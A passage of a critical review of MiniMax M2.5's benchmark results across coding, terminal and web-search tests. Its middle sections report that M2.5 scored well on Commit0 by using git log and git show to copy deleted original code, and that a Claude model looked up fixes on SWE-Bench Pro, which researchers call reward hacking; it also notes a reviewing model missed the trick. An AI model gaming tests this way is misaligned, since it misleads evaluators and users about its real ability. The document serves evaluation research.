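The last stage creates multiple tasks from each pull request. MiniMax's *Post Training Experience and Insights for Agent Models* reports that by M2.1 the company had more than 10,000 runnable pull requests and more than 140,000 tasks, or roughly 14 per pull request. For M2.5, MiniMax reported more than 200,000 environments in total and named 13 languages, including all seven in Multi-SWE-Bench. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Sebastian Raschka considers the pipeline a large part of how MiniMax made the model.

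Some evidence suggests that this training gave M2.5 a strength outside Python. M2.5 led Gemini 3 Pro by two to four points on SWE-Bench Verified, depending on which Gemini score one uses, but by about nine on both Multi-SWE-Bench and SWE-Bench Multilingual. MiniMax also said that M2.1's gains over M2 were largest in multilingual settings. The pattern does not hold against Claude Opus 4.6. M2.5 was 0.6 points behind it on Verified, one point ahead on Multi-SWE-Bench and 3.7 behind on SWE-Bench Multilingual. If the training had given M2.5 an advantage over Opus 4.6 in other languages, it should have appeared on both multilingual tests.

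MiniMax could have tested the explanation directly by training a version of the model on Python tasks alone, but it reported no such experiment. Another possible cause is that M2.5 may have trained on some of the code used in the test, though nothing shows that it did. The 39 projects are public and popular, which makes them natural candidates for MiniMax's collection, and none of the six stages removes projects that appear in benchmarks.

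### SWE-Bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Multilingual is a smaller test of the same kind, with 300 tasks in nine languages. MiniMax ran it the same way as Multi-SWE-Bench. M2.5 scored 74.1%, which is 3.7 points below Opus 4.6. That gap is 11 tasks, or about one standard error. M2.5's score is a little above the 72.0% for GPT-5.2 in the M2.1 table and well above Gemini 3 Pro's 65.0%. M2.5 is probably behind Opus 4.6 on this test, but a new set of 300 tasks could reverse the order.

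SWE-Bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained projects, including business software. Many tasks require changes to several files and could take a professional hours or days. One of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Verified was that hidden tests expected function names that the tasks didn't state. SWE-Bench Pro addresses this fault. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) notes that people added written requirements to the Pro tasks and specified the names that the tests expect.

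Scale AI keeps two of the test's three parts private so that models can't be trained on them. MiniMax must therefore have used the public part, which has 731 tasks, so M2.5's score isn't protected against memorised answers as a score on the private parts would be.

M2.5 scored 55.4%, and OpenAI had reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. M2.5 was 1.9 points behind Opus 4.6, a gap of 14 tasks, which is less than one standard error. All five models in the table are within 3.5 points of each other, so this is a tie. It is arguably a better result for M2.5 than the tie on SWE-Bench Verified, because the tasks are longer and the hidden tests fairer. The leading models have since scored much higher. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a paper from November, lists Claude Opus 5 at 79.2%.

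### Terminal-Bench 2

Terminal-Bench 2 gives an agent a command line on a Linux machine and a task, such as configuring a server or repairing a program that won't compile. A test script checks the result. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each counts for more than a percentage point, and M2.5's score of 51.7% has a standard error of 5.3 points.

MiniMax changed the test in several ways:

- It edited the files that set up the machine for some tasks, to correct faults in the tasks themselves.
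- It gave every task eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory.
- It set the time limit to two hours for every task.
- It installed basic tools such as `curl` and `git` on every machine.
- It reran a task if the agent's final response was empty, though not if the agent ran out of time.

Most of these changes are defensible. An agent shouldn't fail because a task's setup file is broken. But the changes can also raise the score. If a task requires compiling a large program, extra cores speed up the work and a longer limit gives an agent time to recover from a bad start. The limit probably matters only for the slowest tasks, since most of the leading models in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) averaged between 7 and 11 minutes per task, although GPT-5.5 averaged 38. MiniMax did not list the tasks it edited or publish a score on the unmodified test.

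Results for GLM-5, another Chinese model, suggest how much correcting the tasks can raise a score. Wizwand's *Coding on Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a site that collects published scores, lists it at 56.2% on the original tasks and about 61% on a "verified" version.

The scaffold affects scores even more. In Wizwand's *Command-line Interface Tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0*, M2.1 scored 42.7% in Claude Code but 32.6% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower in Claude Code (53.9%) than in Terminus 2 (57.3%). For M2.5, MiniMax chose Claude Code, the scaffold in which its previous model had scored higher.

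Even so, M2.5 trailed GPT-5.2 (54.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro (54.2%) by about two tasks. That is a tie on scores alone, but both rivals ran in Terminus 2 without MiniMax's changes. The 13.7-point gap to Opus 4.6 is about 12 tasks and nearly two standard errors. Since the changes probably helped M2.5, the gap may well be larger under equal conditions.

The May report does not fix the comparison. It describes runs in Terminus 2 on a corrected set of tasks but lists the same 51.7% for M2.5 as in February, so MiniMax most likely carried the old score over. MiniMax also took some of the rival models' scores from their developers' reports.

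A lack of training tasks doesn't explain the weakness, because MiniMax built a separate pipeline, Terminal-Gym, to create them. The pipeline takes questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, and keeps those that have an accepted answer and that an agent could work through at a command line. An agent then writes a container and a test script for each question, and repairs them until the test works. Next, MiniMax removes hints such as file paths from the instructions and drops tasks that prove too easy. MiniMax describes this pipeline for the M2 series as a whole, so M2.5 may have benefited only partly.

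Scores on the successor test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, are now much higher. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% in October. Scores still depend on the scaffold. On the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 78.9% in Claude Code and 74.6% in Terminus 2.

### VIBE-Pro

VIBE-Pro is MiniMax's internal benchmark for building complete applications. These tasks have no existing tests, and two good applications may share hardly any code, so MiniMax has an agent try out the finished program.

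If a request asks for a website where tennis club members can book courts, for example, the model writes the site and MiniMax's system starts it in a container. The checking agent, which runs in Claude Code, then uses the site. It might pick a court, submit the booking form and see whether the slot now appears as taken. It also judges how the site looks. MiniMax averages the results of three runs.

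MiniMax has published more about a similar checker that it used to select training examples. This checker is an agent that first confirms that the application installs, starts and loads without errors, and rejects it if not. It then operates the buttons and forms through Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, and follows the main features from start to finish. Finally, it assesses layout, colours and general design. The agent gives each criterion a pass or a fail and must provide evidence for its verdict. This check is more demanding than asking a model to read the code or look at a screenshot, since a page can look good and still have a button that does nothing.

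M2.5's score of 54.2% is 1.4 points below Opus 4.6's and 1.9 below Sonnet 4.6's, which is consistent with MiniMax's claim that it performs "on par" with the slightly older Opus 4.5. But outsiders cannot confirm any of these scores because MiniMax has not published the tasks. Its descriptions of the test also omit the number of tasks, so nobody can calculate a standard error. They don't specify which model does the checking inside Claude Code or how often its verdicts match a person's. A checker that never reloads the page, for example, would pass a booking site that doesn't save bookings.

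The results also call for caution because MiniMax trained its models on applications that one automated checker had approved, then tested them with another. If both checkers make the same mistakes, M2.5 may have learned to score well in ways that users wouldn't value. Rivals that trained differently would not have that advantage.

A second internal test, HyperTask, sets long application-building jobs with about 100 separate requirements each, which MiniMax scores against criteria written by experts. M2.5 scored 59.4, well behind Opus 4.6 at 75.7 and Sonnet 4.6 at 74.1, so its near-parity on VIBE-Pro evidently did not extend to longer specifications.

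### NL2Repo

NL2Repo asks an agent to write an entire Python library from a description. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* calls it an internal benchmark, but researchers at ByteDance and several universities released a public one with the same name and purpose, *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), in December 2025. MiniMax probably used that test and mislabelled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, run in Claude Code both times, scored 35.9 in MiniMax's runs and 33.4 on the public version in *From Repositories to Training Environments*.

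The public benchmark has 104 tasks, each based on a real library. The agent starts with an empty folder and a document that describes what the library must do and names its functions. The document averages about 18,800 tokens. The agent never sees the original code or tests. When it finishes, the grader runs the original library's tests on the new code, and the task's score is the share that pass. M2.5's 26.6% is therefore the average share of tests passed per task, not the share of libraries it completed. In the December paper, no model passed every test on more than five tasks.

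One mistake can lower a score sharply in this format. If an agent leaves out the file that marks a folder as a Python package, the tests can't load the code, however good it is. Some agents also stop too early. GPT-5 often built part of a library and then waited for a user's approval that never came, and it scored only 21.7%.

M2.5's result is its worst in the table relative to its rivals. It was 17.1 points behind Opus 4.6, 20.2 behind GPT-5.4 and 9.3 behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The December paper measured 39.9% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 27.6% for DeepSeek V3.2, both in OpenHands, so M2.5 was closer to the earlier open-weight models than to Claude. The paper attributed part of Claude's lead to its much larger context window. A smaller window can't be the main problem for M2.5, because M2.7 reached 39.8% with the same context window as M2.5.

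The result also bears on the claim that M2.5 matches Opus at building software. VIBE-Pro and NL2Repo both require building software from scratch. M2.5 was almost level with Opus 4.6 on VIBE-Pro, which MiniMax wrote, but far behind on NL2Repo, which uses fixed tests from outside the company. The two benchmarks reward different things, because a web application can take many forms while a library has to match its specification exactly. But M2.5 also trailed by 16 points on HyperTask, so VIBE-Pro looks like the exception.

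## Outside coding tests and the Git history shortcut

On the day M2.5 was released, OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, ranked M2.5 fourth among the models it had tested, above Claude Sonnet. Eight days later, OpenHands lowered one of the five scores behind that ranking from 50.0% to 18.8% because M2.5 had copied answers that the test's setup left accessible. By June, M2.5 was no longer in the top 15. On SWE-rebench, which uses newly collected bugs, M2.5 scored 11 to 12 points below Claude Opus 4.6, although the two models tie on SWE-Bench Verified.

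### The OpenHands Index

OpenHands (2026) launched its index on 29 January 2026, arguing that the popular SWE-bench leaderboard covers only one kind of work, fixing bugs in Python projects. OpenHands looked at what customers of its cloud service asked agents to do, picked five common kinds of work and chose an existing test for each.

| Kind of work | Test | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving issues | SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes reported bugs |
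| Building from scratch | Commit0 | Writes the missing code of a whole library |
| Frontend development | SWE-Bench Multimodal, in a filtered version | Repairs the parts of a program that users see |
| Software testing | SWT-Bench | Writes tests that reproduce a bug |
| Gathering information | GAIA | Researches the answers to questions |

Every model runs in OpenHands' scaffold, and the overall score is the plain average of the five results. OpenHands also records cost and run time.

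M2.5 came fourth on 12 February, behind only Claude Opus models and GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's model for coding. OpenHands' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) says it was the first open model to beat Claude Sonnet in these tests, and that its price was about a thirteenth of Opus's. OpenHands called the trade-off between cost and quality "basically a two-horse race" between Opus and M2.5. It also said M2.5 was particularly strong at building applications from scratch, which smaller models had usually struggled to do.

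OpenHands was not fully independent of MiniMax, which had given it early access to M2.5 and let its users run the model free for a limited time. The same post advertised that offer. However, OpenHands publishes the full trajectories of its runs, so outsiders can check them.

Its staff also tried M2.5 on everyday jobs: answering review comments on a pull request, assigning open pull requests to suitable reviewers and finding out why a web application displayed wrongly. M2.5 finished every job, sometimes after a little back-and-forth, but it once pushed code to the wrong branch. In the information-gathering test, it occasionally did not put its answer between the required tags, which lowered its score. The score therefore understates how often M2.5 found the right answer, though a program that relied on the tags would also have missed those answers.

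### How Commit0 exposed the original code

*Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can rebuild software libraries. Zhao and colleagues took 54 Python libraries, emptied every public function and deleted the private ones, which only the library itself uses. The agent receives this skeleton, the documentation and the library's unit tests, which it may run any number of times. The same tests are then used to grade the finished code. To prevent copying, Zhao and colleagues blocked web access to the original GitHub repositories. The best agent they tried, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed about 29% of the unit tests in a "lite" set of 16 libraries with fewer functions.

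OpenHands' Commit0 scores are all multiples of one sixteenth (6.25 points), allowing for rounding, so OpenHands must have used the 16-library lite set and counted completed libraries, not individual unit tests. M2.5's original score of 50.0% means it completed eight libraries.

The weakness came from Git, the program developers use to track versions. Git stores each saved version as a commit, and an ordinary copy of a repository includes all earlier commits. OpenHands' setup copied each library with its full history, then added a commit that removed the code, so the answers were still in the earlier commits.

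TinyDB, a small database library, is one of the 16. An agent that finds the library's functions empty can read the documentation, work out how the database should store and retrieve records, and write the code. It can also run `git log` to list the commits, then use `git show` to print a file as it was before the code was removed. If it pastes that file back, the tests pass, since the developers wrote them for this code. Blocking GitHub doesn't prevent this because the original code is already on the agent's machine.

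### How researchers found the pattern

Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University discovered the problem in the trajectories that OpenHands had published. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool for finding odd behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. It works in four steps:

1. A language model describes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out file and project names, so that reading a file in Django and reading one in SymPy get nearly the same description.
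2. A second model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, and the tool plots them on a flat map with similar actions close together.
3. At each point on the map, the tool takes the density of one model's actions and subtracts the average density for the other models. It colours the places where the first model has an excess.
4. A person clicks on points in those places, reads the actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

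For Commit0, the researchers compared M2.5's 940 actions with 17,563 actions by 14 other models and found a cluster of Git commands that stood out for M2.5. In the examples they opened, the agent browsed the history, identified the commits that held the original code and copied it. They then counted these commands with a fixed rule that covers `git log`, `git show` and similar ways of reaching earlier commits, which matched 163 of M2.5's actions (17.3%).

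The pattern was fairly easy to find because there were so many cases. Hodoscope ranked one of these actions first for review, but a person reading M2.5's actions in random order would have come across one after about six. An automated reviewer might still have missed it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a `git log` command from a similar case on SWE-bench, it called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they explained the trick.

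### The scores after the repair

OpenHands fixed this by switching to shallow copies, which contain only the latest commit, and reran the test. Neubig (2026) published new results for five models on 20 February in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*. The table adds the number of completed libraries and the share of each original score that was lost, both calculated from his percentages.

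| Model | Before | After | Libraries | Share of score lost | Run time before | Run time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 8 → 3 | 63% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4 → 2 | 50% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 10 → 8 | 20% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 5 → 3 | 40% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 3 → 1 | 67% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

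M2.5 completed five fewer libraries, and each of the other models completed two fewer. Kimi K2 Thinking's score fell by two thirds, a slightly larger share than M2.5's, while GPT-5.2-Codex's fell by only a fifth. But a drop of two libraries is weak evidence of copying, because a model's result can easily vary by one or two libraries when it repeats the same test.

The case against M2.5's original score is much stronger, because its trajectories show the copying and its run time nearly quadrupled after the Git history was removed. The original run time of 376 seconds might have raised suspicion earlier, since it was less than half of GPT-5.2-Codex's and OpenHands had found in January that open models were generally slower than closed ones. M2.1's run time rose almost as steeply as M2.5's, which suggests that it had used the shortcut too. DeepSeek's run time fell, which is hard to reconcile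 with heavy copying.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of M2.5's original score came from copied code. Five libraries out of eight is consistent with that, if the second run shows what M2.5 could have written unaided in the first. Models other than the five may also have looked at the history. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan report in a shorter post about the tool, *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), that Claude Opus found it too, but Neubig's table has no Claude model.

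M2.5's new score of 18.8% is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 10 points, because the test covered only 16 libraries. It still weakens OpenHands' launch-day claim that M2.5 is strong at building from scratch. Without access to the Git history, M2.5 completed three libraries and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. MiniMax's own NL2Repo result also suggests that this is one of M2.5's weaker areas, since the model scored 17 points below Opus 4.6 at writing Python libraries.

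### M2.5's rank after the repair

A loss of 31.2 points on one of five equally weighted tests lowers the average by 6.2 points. Neubig did not say how this affected M2.5's rank. A snapshot of the index that OpenHands posted on Hugging Face on 2 June 2026 lists the top 15 models, and M2.5 is not among them.

New releases explain part of the fall, but at least seven of the 15 models were already out when M2.5 appeared. They include Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an average of 53.0, and two open-weight rivals, GLM-5 at 49.4 and Kimi K2.5 at 49.2. If OpenHands still ranks M2.5, its average must be 49.2 or lower, because Kimi K2.5 is last on the list. M2.5 would then be at least 3.8 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had beaten in February. The repair alone is large enough to have caused this reversal, although OpenHands may have revised other scores since then.

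About three months after the index launched, Michelini and Neubig reported in *The OpenHands Index* that Claude and GPT models led at building from scratch. They recommended DeepSeek V3.2 as the inexpensive model, at a tenth of Claude's price. They mentioned MiniMax only as one of the companies whose models they had added.

### Was it the benchmark's fault or the model's?

Neubig said that "the issue was with the benchmark setup, not the model itself," and that M2.5 remained a capable model with strong results on other benchmarks. His argument has some merit, since developers consult the Git history all the time, and it makes sense to restore a working function that a colleague deleted rather than rewrite it. Neubig doesn't say whether OpenHands had told the agents not to use the history.

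Zhong and colleagues treat the behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The purpose here was to write the code, and Zhao and colleagues had blocked the original repositories to try to prevent copying.

The setup made the score invalid, and OpenHands was responsible for fixing that setup. But the other models had the same open history, and the Git commands still stood out as typical of M2.5, so users can also learn something about the model from the episode. If a company asked M2.5 to rewrite a module from scratch because the old code had a licensing problem, it would be wise to delete the Git history first. All of this could be true even if M2.5 didn't mean to deceive anyone, and the researchers don't say that it did.

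MiniMax's training may have encouraged the model to copy answers from the Git history. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* defines the reward at each step as a weighted sum, α·r(process) + β·r(speed) + r(performance). The speed term rises as the agent's completion time falls relative to a reference time. MiniMax added it to teach its models to run tools in parallel, but if a training task left the answer in the Git history, an agent that copied it would be rewarded both for passing the tests and for finishing quickly. The paper doesn't say whether any training tasks exposed answers this way, so this explanation is a guess.

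### Similar leaks in the SWE-Bench tests

SWE-bench has had a related problem. If the agent's copy of a project includes commits made after the bug report, one of them contains the developers' fix. A researcher reported this loophole to the benchmark's maintainers in September 2025. It resurfaced when the makers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, first tested it with outdated container images that still exposed the later commits. Newer images had apparently closed the leak. Zhong and colleagues found that 132 of the model's 4,006 actions used `git log` or `git show`.

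MiniMax also reported M2.5 results on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Bench Multilingual, which have weaknesses similar to those of SWE-Bench Verified. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The audit found that in 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its maximum setting, the model had looked up the fix instead of working it out. The model's score dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the Git history and restricted internet access. Scores on SWE-Bench Multilingual also fell when Cursor restricted internet access.

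The evaluation settings in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* do not specify whether MiniMax blocked access to Git history or the internet during the SWE-Bench tests. This omission is not evidence that M2.5's scores were too high. MiniMax may have used repaired images without mentioning it, and neither the Carnegie Mellon paper nor Cursor's audit found M2.5 copying a fix on an SWE-Bench test. M2.5's score of 75.8% in the official SWE-Bench Verified run, which Willison reproduced, is also some reassurance because MiniMax did not control that setup.

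Still, a model that took the shortcut readily on Commit0 might take it elsewhere, and this is easy to check. MiniMax could publish its trajectories, as OpenHands does. Anyone with enough computing power could also run the downloaded model with and without the later commits.

### SWE-rebench and Vibe Code Bench

M2.5 trailed Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 not only in SWE-rebench's February round but also in January's, according to AI-Radar.

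| Model | January 2026 (48 tasks) | February 2026 (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, medium setting | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% |
| M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% |

The organisers changed the test between the rounds, so M2.5's 15-point rise does not show that the model improved. According to AI Productivity, they replaced a limit of 80 steps per task with a context window of 128,000 tokens and stopped giving models worked demonstrations. Every model in the table scored higher in February, so comparisons make sense only within a round.

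In January, M2.5 scored 12.1 points below Opus 4.6, a gap of roughly six tasks. Like the February gap, this could be partly luck, since M2.5's score on 48 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists much smaller errors for the rival models, between 0.9 and 2.1 points. Those errors are too small to include the luck of which 48 tasks the organisers picked, and probably reflect only variation between repeated runs. The two rounds can't simply be added together, because the February round used issues filed since 2 January and may share tasks with January's.

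The January round also shows how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best headline score on SWE-Bench Verified when M2.5 came out, scored only 43.8%, about two tasks more than M2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 47.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 46.7%.

Even with these reservations, the two rounds fit poorly with the tie on SWE-Bench Verified. In both, M2.5 scored almost the same as Qwen3-Coder-Next, another open-weight Chinese model, and well below Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The difference could come from familiarity with the older bugs, but also from harder tasks or a scaffold that suits M2.5 less well.

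Vals AI's Vibe Code Bench tests a different skill, building complete web applications from a written description. Vals AI lists M2.5 at 14.85%, far below the 54.2% that MiniMax reported on VIBE-Pro, its own test of application building, but the two tests use different tasks and grading. The Vibe Code Bench score is low, but judging whether M2.5 did worse than its rivals would require their scores on the same version of the test.

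## BrowseComp and the other search and tool-use tests

In MiniMax's own comparison, M2.5 scored 76.3% on BrowseComp, 7.7 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 but well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and possibly ahead of GPT-5.2. It trailed Opus 4.6 by more on two other search tests, one of which MiniMax built, but beat it on one part of a function-calling test.

The scores below come from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, which also includes Toolathlon, a test of working with many different software tools.

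| Test | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | M2.5 minus Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 76.3 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 82.7 | 85.9 | −7.7 |
| Wide Search | 70.3 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 77.9 | – | −9.1 |
| RISE | 50.2 | 68.5 | 58.8 | 63.3 | – | −18.3 |
| Toolathlon | 38.3 | 47.2 | 44.8 | 54.6 | 48.8 | −8.9 |

### What BrowseComp asks

OpenAI published BrowseComp in 2025. Its 1,266 questions cover subjects such as entertainment, science, history, politics and geography. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that people wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to check. The writers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them.

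An invented question of this type might read: "A lighthouse keeper published one book of bird drawings. A ship named after him sank within ten years of its launch, and his granddaughter competed at the Winter Olympics. What was the book called?" None of the clues contains a name, date or place to type into a search engine. An agent might start with ships that sank soon after launch, find that several were named after the wrong people, and then try Olympic skiers. But once it has a candidate for the keeper, a few searches are enough to check the ship, the granddaughter and the book.

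The short answers also make grading simple. An LLM judge compares the agent's final answer with the correct one and marks it right or wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge in *WebExplorer*. MiniMax did not name the judge it used for M2.5. The questions are hard for people too. Liu and colleagues note that human annotators failed to solve more than half of them in two hours.

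A model can sometimes answer from memory rather than by searching. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on its own model, the Chinese company StepFun tested this by removing the search tools. Gemini 3 Pro still answered 25.2% of the questions, but M2.1 answered only 1.3%. M2.1's score therefore came almost entirely from searching, and the same is probably true of M2.5, which is about the same size.

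### The WebExplorer agent

MiniMax ran M2.5 in the agent framework from *WebExplorer*. Twelve of that paper's 15 authors worked at MiniMax. The agent has two tools:

- **Search** takes one or more queries and returns the top ten Google results for each, with a title, an address and a short extract.
- **Browse** takes a page's address and a question about the page. A service called Jina fetches the full text, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the paper, reads it and answers the question.

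In the lighthouse example, the agent might open a long local history to check whether the keeper published a book. The second model would read the page and return only a short answer, which saves tokens. But the score then depends partly on the second model. If that model misses a footnote about the book, M2.5 never receives that information. MiniMax did not say which model read the pages in M2.5's runs.

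M2.5 was probably trained on questions similar to BrowseComp's. To create training data, Liu and colleagues had a model write a question from facts found on the web, then rewrite it five times, each time removing obvious clues or making names and dates vaguer. They gave the model three real BrowseComp questions as examples. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes much the same method for the M2 models, in which a question is rewritten to obscure the people and things in it until only strong agents can solve it. This is a legitimate way to teach search, but it may help M2.5 more on BrowseComp than on research questions in other forms.

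### Starting over at 59,000 tokens

For BrowseComp, MiniMax added a rule that the scaffold discards all history once the agent has used more than 30% of the maximum context, or about 59,000 of M2.5's 196,608 tokens. The May report specifies that the scaffold deletes the model's replies and the tool results, leaving the question and the instructions.

How soon this happens depends on how much text each step adds. The small model that Liu and colleagues trained used just over 40,000 tokens for about 16 tool calls, or roughly 2,500 per call. At that rate, M2.5 would start over after about 24 calls.

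Deleting the agent's work while 70% of the window is still free can help because a long history often means that the agent has gone wrong. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a paper on a medical search agent, explains that an agent that has used up its context has often chosen a poor plan early on and kept adding useless searches to it. If M2.5 had spent 24 calls assuming that the lighthouse was in Scotland, every later step would build on that assumption. After a reset, it has only the question and may begin with the Olympics instead.

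StepFun compares the rule to giving the model several attempts. If an agent has a 30% chance of finding the answer before each reset and always recognises it when it does, three attempts raise its chance of solving the question to 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. BrowseComp suits this approach because its answers are easy to check. On a question where a wrong answer looks as good as the right one, the agent would stop at the first plausible answer.

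The agent also loses anything useful it had found, including correct clues. It has no record of which ships it has ruled out, so it may check them again. A question that requires more than 59,000 tokens of evidence at once becomes practically impossible to answer. This may be why such rules help less on harder searches. *LoHoSearch* (2026) introduces a test with longer searches than BrowseComp's. The best strategy in the paper, which combined a full reset with a step that checks the answer, added 14.0 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on the harder test.

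Resets also cost money, because a model that keeps starting over takes many more steps. StepFun's model averaged 86 steps per question without context management and 302 with full resets. DeepSeek, whose report made the full reset popular, warned in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that comparisons between models should account for the computing actually used. MiniMax did not report how many steps or resets it allowed M2.5, but it said M2.5 needed about 20% fewer search rounds than M2.1.

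### How much context management adds

The model card that MiniMax published with M2.1 in December 2025 gives BrowseComp scores with and without context management for seven models.

| Model | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.1 | 47.4 | 62.0 | +14.6 |
| M2 | 44.0 | 56.9 | +12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.6 | 26.1 | +6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0 | 57.8 | +20.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8 | 59.2 | +21.4 |
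| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 70.0 | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 67.6 | +16.2 |

For most of these models, context management raised the score by more than the gap between M2.5 and Opus 4.6. Scores with and without it are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

It also matters what the scaffold keeps when it reaches the limit. M2.1 had the same 30% limit as M2.5, but its scaffold kept the first response, the last five responses and the tool outputs, while M2.5's kept none of these. DeepSeek V3.2's scores in the table match those in DeepSeek's own report, where the 67.6 comes from full resets. The "with" column therefore mixes at least two rules.

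Two experiments each compared the rules on a single model. StepFun ran its model on 200 BrowseComp questions and got 49.5% without context management, 57.0% when the agent continued from a summary, 58.0% when it kept the first and most recent steps, and 66.0% with full resets. *AgentSwing* (2026) reports the same order for DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 48.5% with summaries, 52.0% when the agent kept its last five steps, and 58.0% with full resets.

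M2.5 scored 14.3 points higher than M2.1, so the rule change could account for about half of the rise. MiniMax could have settled this by running M2.1 with full resets or M2.5 with the old rule, but it published neither result.

The same model can get very different scores even with the same kind of rule. With full resets, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 67.6% in DeepSeek's own runs but 58.0% in *AgentSwing*. DeepSeek let the agent fill 80% of its 128,000-token window before a reset, while *AgentSwing* reset it at 40% and capped runs at 400 turns. The search tools may also have differed.

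MiniMax gave no score for M2.5 without context management, either at the release or in the May report. Results for other models allow a rough estimate. Full resets added 10.6 points in *QuarkMedSearch*, and on the full benchmark they added 16.2 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 17.4 for StepFun's model. If M2.5 gained a similar amount, it would score between 59% and 66% without resets. The true figure could be lower, because M2.1 gained 14.6 points from a rule that worked less well for other models.

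The May report itself mixes the two kinds of score. It gives the improvement on BrowseComp from M2 to M2.7 as 33.8 points, but this compares M2.7's 77.8% with M2's score without context management, 44.0%. Measured from M2's 56.9% with context management, the improvement is 20.9 points, and some of that may come from the switch to full resets.

### The claimed lead in search

In transcriptions of the February chart, Opus 4.6 scores 84.0, M2.5 76.3, GPT-5.2 65.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 59.2. The May report also lists 84.0 for Opus 4.6, which contradicts the press reports that M2.5 won.

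Unlike the gap on SWE-Bench Verified, this 7.7-point gap is too large to be due to chance. It amounts to about 97 of the 1,266 questions and is nearly five times the standard error of 1.6 points. Differences in setup could explain part of it, because MiniMax probably copied the rivals' scores from their makers. The May table gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a BrowseComp score but none for Wide Search or RISE, though MiniMax could easily have run all three tests if it had run that model in WebExplorer. Anthropic may have given Opus 4.6 better search tools or a better rule for managing its context. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, warns that BrowseComp scores from different scaffolds are not strictly comparable.

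However, Opus 4.6 also did better on the other search tests. RISE is an internal benchmark, so MiniMax must have run Opus 4.6 on it itself, and M2.5 scored 18.3 points lower. M2.5 is very unlikely to have been the better searcher.

The comparison is less fair to GPT-5.2. The February chart uses 65.8, which MiniMax had listed two months earlier as GPT-5.2's score *without* context management. The score it listed with context management was 70.0, which would reduce M2.5's lead from 10.5 points to 6.3. That remaining lead is about as large as the gain from full resets over milder rules in the two experiments above, so GPT-5.2 might match M2.5 under the same rule.

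The label may be wrong, though. StepFun's report also gives 65.8 for GPT-5.2, but lists it among the scores with context management. The report doesn't mark the figure as unofficial, so MiniMax and StepFun may have taken the same number from OpenAI and interpreted it differently. Either way, the chart does not establish that M2.5 searches better than GPT-5.2.

M2.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro looks much safer. The chart used Gemini's score with context management, and the 17.1-point gap is more than twice the difference the rules made in either experiment. M2.5 was at the top among open-weight models, but others scored nearly as high. *QuarkMedSearch* lists GLM-5 at 75.9% and Kimi K2.5 at 74.9%, both with context management. M2.5's lead over GLM-5 is about five questions.

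"Industry-leading" was therefore fair only if MiniMax meant open-weight models, among which M2.5 shared the lead. Scores have since risen well above these. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the open-weight Kimi K3 at 91.2%.

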